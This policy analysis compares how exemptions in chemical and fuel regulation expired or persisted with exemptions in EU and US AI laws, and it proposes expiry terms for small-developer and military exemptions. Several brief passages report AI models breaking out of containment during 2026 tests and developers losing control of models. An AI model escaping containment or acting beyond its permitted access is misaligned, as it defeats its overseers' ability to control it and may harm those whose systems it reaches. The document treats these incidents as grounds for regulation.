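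Famous examples like these are a poor guide to how often legislators renew expiring provisions. They also don't show that the renewals were wrong, since the original reason for a provision may still have applied. A better sign of routine renewal is officials extending a provision without receiving the evidence they asked for.

The solder exemption comes close to this. Its wording stayed the same from 2003 until 2025, and the latest applicants won a renewal even though member-state experts found their evidence inadequate. The Commission warned that it must consider refusing the next renewal if data are missing. That warning will probably have little effect unless companies believe the Commission would act on it.

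### The cases compared

The table covers the main chemical and fuel cases, grouped by design. "None" means that the exemption has no sunset.

| Exemption | Design | If nobody acts | Who has to make the case | Intended end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Methyl bromide, critical uses | Renewable term | Ends | Growers and their government | Yearly from 2005 | Ended; last approval was for 2025 |
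| CFC inhalers | Renewable term | Ends | Companies and their government | 2003 in the EU | Ended; last use worldwide due to stop in 2016 |
| CFC-113 in Russian aerospace | Renewable term | Ends | Russian government | Yearly from 2007 | Ended, apparently after 2015 |
| Chlordane and other early pesticides | Renewable term | Ends | Registered country | May 2009 | Ended on time |
| HBCD in insulation | Renewable term | Ends | Registered country | Five years | Ended, 2017–2021 |
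| PFOA and PFOS foam in South Korea | Renewable term | Ends | South Korean government | June 2026 | Extended to June 2030 |
| Laboratory use of ozone-depleting chemicals | Renewable term until 2019 | Ended; now continues | Expert panel, to show alternatives | 2005, then later dates | Made indefinite |
| Lead solder in electronics | Renewable term | Continues once a company applies | Applicant | July 2021 | Renewed in 2025 |
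| Small refineries, renewable fuel | Renewable term | Ends, but can return | Refinery, with doubts resolved in its favour | 2011 | 29 exemptions for 2025 |
| PFAS foam at US bases | Renewable term | Ends | Secretary of Defense | October 2024 | Postponed repeatedly |
| Groom Lake waste data | Renewable term | Ends | President | One year | Renewed for at least two decades |
| Toxic air pollution, US plants | Renewable term | Ends | President | Two years | Too recent to judge |
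| Looser lead limits for small refiners | Fixed end date | Legal protection ends | Refiners, to get more time | October 1982 | Ended by July 1983 |
| UV-328 in aircraft | Fixed end date | Ends | Members, to reopen the ban again | End of 2030 | Too recent to judge |
| Old US coal plants | Event: major modification | Continues | Regulator | About 30 years of plant life | Over 40% of 1977 boilers still active in 2018 |
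| US hazardous-waste sites awaiting permits | Event: permit decision | Continues | Regulator | When the EPA decided | Lasted for years |
| Pesticides already on sale in the US | Duty to review | Continues | Regulator, in practice | October 1976 | Review finished after 2000 |
| PFOS, open-ended purposes | Duty to review | Continues | Treaty members | None | Cut from eight to one |
| DDT against disease | Duty to review | Continues | Treaty members | None | Continues |
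| Leaded aviation fuel | None | Continues | EPA and FAA | None until the 2030 goal | Continues |
| Ozone-depleting feedstocks | None | Continues | Treaty members | None | Use grew 163% from 2000 to 2024 |
| Methyl bromide, quarantine and pre-shipment | None | Continues | Treaty members | None | About 8,000 tonnes in 2024 |
| PFAS foam on US Navy ships | None | Continues | Congress | None | Continues |
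| Diesel trucks already on US roads | None | Continues | Congress | When trucks wore out | Federal exemption stayed |
| EU defence exemptions for chemicals | Set by each country | Varies | Varies | None in REACH | No public count |
| CFCs and halons in old equipment | None | Continues | Treaty members | None | Still leaking |
| CFATS | Expiry of the whole rule | Rule ends | Supporters of the rule | July 2023 | Rule lapsed |

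Six exemptions in the table clearly ended by design, five with renewable terms and one with a fixed date. Among those that continue by default, regulators eventually finished reviewing old American pesticides, and treaty members removed most of the open-ended purposes for PFOS. But no exemption without a sunset is known to have ended.

Only five of the 12 exemptions with a renewable term have ended. In all five, anyone who wanted more time had to persuade other governments. South Korea also had to do this, and succeeded. In the other six cases, either the user's own government or a regulator could grant more time, or the expert panel had to show that alternatives existed. None of those six exemptions has ended, though one is too recent to judge.

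Exemptions that ended also tended to become harder to obtain. Governments stopped new CFC inhalers from qualifying automatically, and a Stockholm Convention exemption closes permanently once its last registration expires. Small refineries in the United States, by contrast, can get an exemption again after a lapse.

A few selected cases can't prove that any of these features caused an exemption to end. The five renewable exemptions that ended come from only two treaties, so they are not independent tests. Negotiators may also choose short terms for uses that already look easy to replace. If so, those uses would have ended soon under any design. The contrast between American and foreign nurseries that used methyl bromide is one of the few pieces of evidence against that explanation.

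## Whether the record predicts anything about AI law

The argument from chemicals and fuels to AI can be set out in four steps:

1. Exemptions that nobody had to renew have often outlasted their reasons.
2. Identifiable causes explain much of this, such as organized beneficiaries, missing data and a default that favours keeping the exemption.
3. The exemptions in AI law share many of those causes.
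4. So AI exemptions without an effective expiry date will also tend to persist.

### How well each step holds up

At least six exemptions that continued by default outlasted the claim or timetable used to justify them. They covered old coal plants, diesel trucks, older pesticides, ozone-depleting feedstocks, pre-shipment methyl bromide, and leaded fuel in aircraft that can burn UL94. The reason may still hold for at least three others, which cover DDT against malaria, firefighting foam on Navy ships, and laboratory use of ozone-depleting chemicals. Six out of nine is enough to say that such exemptions often outlast their justification, but the nine are not a random sample, so they can't be used to estimate the rate.

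It is harder to establish why exemptions last, because anyone who knows that one lasted can usually find an explanation. One test is whether the same causes were present where an exemption ended. Small refiners had a strong shared interest in looser lead limits and sued to keep them, but lost them within about six years. Organized beneficiaries are therefore not enough to save an exemption. There is better evidence that exemptions last when they continue by default. American nurseries kept methyl bromide under the quarantine exemption, which needs no renewal, while nurseries abroad had to seek yearly approval and eventually lost it.

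Two of the causes are clearly present in AI law. Most of its exemptions continue if nobody acts, and developers below the compute thresholds rarely have to report what their models can do. Some beneficiaries are also well organized. In a July letter, dozens of companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, opposed federal limits on open-weight models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Past investment is probably a weaker cause for AI than for coal plants, because software is usually cheaper to adapt.

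The first three steps are also not enough to support the conclusion, because an exemption persists only if its reason weakens and the provision survives anyway. If the reason has a 70 percent chance of weakening, and the exemption would then have a 70 percent chance of surviving, the chance of persistence is only 49 percent.

### Bias in the choice of cases

Scholars and campaigners write about exemptions that lingered, and seldom about those that ended quietly. Six cases against three gives odds of 2 to 1 that an exemption persists. If an exemption that persists is five times as likely to be studied, the true odds are 0.4 to 1, which means 29 percent of exemptions persist. If it is ten times as likely, the share is 17 percent. In either case, the argument would predict trouble for only a minority of AI exemptions.

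Some of the evidence is less exposed to this bias. The Stockholm Convention's register lists all its specific exemptions, not just the well-known ones, and only one country has used the process for extending them. Because these exemptions expire by default, the register supports the claim that design affects how long exemptions last. It also shows that many exemptions do not last. Comparing exemptions for the same chemical, such as the two for methyl bromide, also helps because the hazard is the same.

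A fairer test would list every exemption in a set of laws on the day they passed and check each one 20 years later. Without such a study, the record is more useful for identifying risky designs than for estimating how often exemptions fail.

### Whether AI moves too fast for the comparison

AI changes in months, while most of the chemical cases took decades. Fast change can make the reason for an exemption out of date sooner, though it might also make the exemption irrelevant before it could persist. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, it will fall by a factor of 2.8 between California's yearly reviews of its definitions, and by a factor of 64 between the European Commission's full reports on the AI Act, which will come four years apart.

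A better version of the objection draws on an argument Amodei made in June 2026. He said nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 exactly how AI's risks would appear, so laws written then might have imposed pointless duties and missed the main dangers. Ending an exemption achieves little if the rule itself misses the hazard. This limits the comparison, since regulators knew which chemical they were controlling. It is also a reason to review the rule along with its exemptions.

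Software also has no equivalent of a boiler that runs for 40 years, which weakens the comparison with old coal plants, but only for the exemption that covers existing systems. The research, military, open-weight and small-developer exemptions cover new models, much as the leaded aviation fuel exemption covers new aircraft. Some existing systems, such as AI in a lift or a medical device, may also stay in service for many years.

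### The direction of recent amendments

Legislators have already amended AI laws faster than Congress ever revised the rules for coal plants, so AI exemptions may be easier to correct. But some of the changes have weakened the laws. The EU's 2026 amendment enlarged the exemption for existing systems and extended small-firm relief to larger firms, and New York narrowed its RAISE Act before it took effect. California moved toward stricter rules in September 2026, with new auditing laws and an order for safety regulations.

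Three jurisdictions are too few to establish a trend, but they do show that frequent amendments do not always correct a law's flaws. Companies that want a wider exemption can use an open legislative process as easily as people who want a narrower one.

### Hazards without tonnes

Regulators could measure methyl bromide in tonnes, but they have no agreed unit for the danger of an AI model. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that a legislative proposal from OpenAI specified how federal law would override state law in far more detail than it specified measurement methods or thresholds.

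Poor measurement makes it harder to prove that an AI exemption has outlasted its reason. It also makes the exemption more likely to persist, because defenders can always say the evidence is incomplete. Chemical measurement was sometimes poor too. Governments relied on a 0.5 percent leakage rate for feedstocks until scientists sampling the air found much higher losses.

Some AI exemptions may deserve to last. The laboratory exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals deserved to, because the amounts were tiny and someone had to keep reporting them. A university that studies small models offline has a similar case for a lasting exemption. So predicting that an exemption will survive does not necessarily mean predicting that the regulation will fail.

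### What current American proposals exempt

Many state AI laws lack sunset clauses, according to an article in Lawfare. The main federal proposals include end dates for some provisions, but rarely for the exemptions.

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have preempted, or overridden, state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption works much like an exemption from state law, and in this draft it had a sunset clause. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that a company with revenue of $50 million or less would not have counted as a frontier developer. California and New York have no such revenue minimum.

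The sponsors removed that floor from the basic definition when they introduced a shorter bill in July. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), anyone who trains a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is a frontier developer, but only a "large" one must publish a safety framework. A developer is large if it has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI development over 36 months. A company like Safe Superintelligence could spend billions and still not have to publish a framework until its revenue exceeded $50 million.

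The July bill would also let a Commerce Department official raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. The official would review them at least every two years to decide whether to raise them. If capable models became cheaper to train, the exemption would grow, and the official could not lower the thresholds to shrink it. Sparing smaller companies was part of the bill's appeal. Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said it focused on "the handful of companies developing the most powerful frontier AI models", according to Rep. Obernolte's office.

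Under the bill, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, but a provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90. To renew a final order, the Secretary would need a new finding based on the facts at that time. By contrast, the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office mentions no end date for the thresholds or for the preemption of state laws such as SB 53. The bill could have required fresh evidence to renew these exemptions too.

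The July bill is stricter than California's law in one respect, because a developer would have to report losing control of a model even if nobody was hurt. That requirement might cover some of the break-ins that happened during tests in 2026. But like the state laws, the bill excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk.

By 17 September, 11 AI bills had cleared committee but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

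A draft bill written by Anthropic leaked in October. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that under the draft the government could block a model only for a few kinds of foreseeable and imminent disaster, and only by persuading a federal court. It would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. After safety advocates objected, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws.

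David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, attacked Anthropic's draft from the other side. Its threshold was 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which Sacks said would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). Sacks has a point, since start-ups will be able to afford larger training runs. But more efficient training lets dangerous models stay under a fixed threshold, and raising it would not solve that problem. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had told Fortune (2026) that many of the rules the company favoured exempted firms with low revenue or training costs, or covered only the most advanced models.

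Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five principles for legislation in November: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a controlled pace of development. Amodei suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. That would regulate internal use, which EU law arguably does not. The essay is an early outline, so any exemptions and end dates would depend on how Congress turned it into a bill.

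Three bills were under consideration by early December: the SAFE AI Act, the MONITOR Act and a revised FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that none would override stronger state laws, a large change from the summer. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test models both before a company used them internally and before it released them. But most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, which amounts to a temporary exemption for everyone. If the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, it would fall almost fivefold in that time.

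### Forecasts for five kinds of exemption

The forecasts below are judgements based on the cases and proposals described so far, and none comes from a source. All but one are for 31 December 2031.

| Exemption | Forecast | Confidence | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | The EU still exempts development before release, whatever the model's size | 75% | An amendment in force that limits the exemption by compute, capability or risk |
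| Military | The EU AI Act still excludes military, defence and national security systems, with no end date | 95% | An amendment or court ruling that brings some of these systems under the Act |
| Open-weight, EU | Qualifying models without systemic risk are still exempt from two documentation duties | 80% | An amendment that ends the exemption or gives it an expiry date |
| Open-weight, US | By the end of 2028, a federal law or formal policy provides for tests of leading American open-weight models before release | 60% | No such law or policy by that date |
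| Small developer | No American law imposes catastrophic-risk duties on a developer below its compute threshold because of what its model can do | 65% | A federal or state law or regulation that does so |
| Existing systems | The EU still sets no final date for unchanged high-risk systems sold to private customers | 80% | An amendment that sets one |

The Commission's report on the whole AI Act is due in August 2029. If it recommended a limit on the research exemption, legislators would have 28 months to pass one before the forecast date. The break-ins of 2026 give them a reason to act sooner. If the exemption survives, that would count as persistence for the largest developers, whose containment has already failed several times, but not for most universities.

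The EU's military exclusion has no expiry date, governments regard national security as their own business, and outsiders lack the data to challenge the exclusion. Legislators are more likely to regulate particular uses than to end it. One example is the HALO Act, a US Senate bill on autonomous strikes and domestic mass surveillance, described in *Schiff Introduces Comprehensive Legislation to Enact Commonsense Guardrails* (Sen. Schiff's office, 2026). Because of secrecy, the public may never learn whether the reasons for the EU exclusion still hold.

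**Open-weight models.** The EU exemption saves developers little and already leaves out models with systemic risk, so few people have much reason to attack it. The American position is less stable. The White House left open models out of a voluntary testing plan, and a president can change that plan without Congress. Attackers are using open models, and the best open models trail closed ones by only a few months. The confidence is only 60 percent because the companies that signed the July letter will resist a change. They may accept testing more readily than a ban, though, and even Amodei, whose company did not sign, says he has never advocated a ban.

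**Small developer.** Sponsors advertise that their bills spare start-ups, and the July bill would let thresholds only rise. Both suggest that the exemption will last even as the reason for it weakens. If the exemption does change, distillation is the most likely cause. The July bill already extends emergency orders to later models trained largely on a suspended model's outputs, although an order would bind only the original developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act with them.

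**Existing systems.** Many software products will lose this exemption when they are redesigned, or will leave the market, so it may cover few of them by 2031. Long-lived machines will probably make up much of what it still covers. Once technical standards are ready, the original reason for exempting those machines will be weaker, but their makers will still benefit from the exemption, and it will continue without renewal.

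If these confidence levels are accurate, one or two of the six forecasts should prove wrong. The errors may occur together, because a single EU amendment could change four of the exemptions.

### Expiry terms for a small-developer exemption

The table shows how California's exemption from the safety-framework duty could expire by default and how the terms would differ for a military system under a national law.

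| | Small developer | Military system |
|---|---|---|
| Who applies | Any developer that has trained a model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations and wants to stay exempt | The responsible minister, for one named system |
| What they register | In public: the models and the expiry date. In confidence: compute, test results and any other models used to generate training data | In secret: the system, its tasks and its test results. In public: the number of exempt systems of each type |
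| Measure | Scores on tests of cyberattack, biological and loss-of-control abilities | Error rates in realistic trials, such as how often the system mistakes civilian objects for targets |
| Term | 12 months | 12 months, or 90 days if urgent need rules out testing |
| Default at expiry | The framework duty applies in full | Units return to the last tested version or stop using the system |
| Copies already released | Users may keep them; the developer stops official downloads until it complies | The armed forces update or disable them; transfer to civilian use ends the exemption |

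A training run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations costs about $1.4 million at the prices used earlier, so very small firms would not have to apply. The limit would also cover a developer that trained many models just below 10<sup>26</sup>. Each developer would register all its models, including small ones distilled from larger ones.

The test scores that end the exemption should be fixed numbers rather than comparisons with the most advanced models, which the EU AI Act uses. The regulator should also choose the evaluator. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI warned that under Anthropic's draft, unlicensed auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Fees on the largest developers could pay for the tests, as higher registration fees paid for faster pesticide reviews.

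The length of the term depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. At the eight-month halving rate, the compute needed falls by a factor of g in 8 × log<sub>2</sub> g months. A regulator willing to accept a threefold change between reviews would need a term of about 12.7 months. Over a five-year term, the compute needed would fall about 180-fold.

A developer would apply for renewal 90 days before expiry, with new test results. If the regulator was late in deciding, the exemption would continue for 60 days and then end. This would avoid the kind of overrun that kept the lead solder exemption in force for years. Ending the exemption might be unfair to a developer that had done nothing wrong, but the developer would only have to publish a framework, not shut down.

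Nobody can recall published weights, so they need an earlier check, and a developer would have to register a model and wait 30 days before publishing its weights. Suppose the limit on a cyberattack test is 50 points. On 1 March 2028 a developer registers a model that scores 40, and in November it trains another that scores 55. The exemption would end at once, and the developer could not release the new model until it had a framework. People who had downloaded the old model could keep it. The terms would cover every model released after the day legislators proposed them, so that developers could not avoid them by rushing to release models before the law took effect.

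The military measure is based on errors because armies buy targeting systems for their dangerous abilities, so a high capability score would not reveal a fault. The default must also be safe during a war, when switching a system off may lead to deaths. Returning to a tested version is usually less dangerous than having no system. The minister could also sign another 90-day exemption after giving reasons to a parliamentary committee.

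### The case against expiry dates

An exemption that may end in 12 months is worth less to a start-up than a permanent one. If a framework costs $1 million and the developer has a 20 percent chance of losing its exemption next year, the expected cost is $200,000. That is much less than the cost without an exemption, but a company with six months of cash might be unable to pay the full $1 million if it lost the exemption. Published test limits would reduce the uncertainty, because a developer could estimate how close its next model would come to them.

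Each renewal is also another chance to lobby. Large companies can afford to return every year, as owners of small refineries have done, while public-interest groups may run out of money or attention. Tying renewal to a test score would leave less to argue about each time, although some of the lobbying would shift to the choice of tests and limits.

The most serious danger is that opponents use the deadline to weaken the whole rule. The EU's 2026 amendment is one warning, because it postponed rules and widened exemptions together. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) reports that the June draft in the United States, which would have overridden state AI laws, would also have extended through fiscal 2035 a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information. This could have given supporters of the older law a reason to accept the override.

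The risk of losing a rule can outweigh the benefit of ending its exemption. Suppose a rule covers 90 percent of a hazard and exempts the rest. Ending the exemption would add 10 percent, but losing the rule would give up 90. If each review could do either, it would be worthwhile only if it was more than nine times as likely to end the exemption as to destroy the rule. A vote in a divided legislature may not meet that test. An agency that can end exemptions but cannot repeal the law is much more likely to meet it, so the expiry terms should let the agency decide whether to renew the exemption and keep the rule itself permanent.
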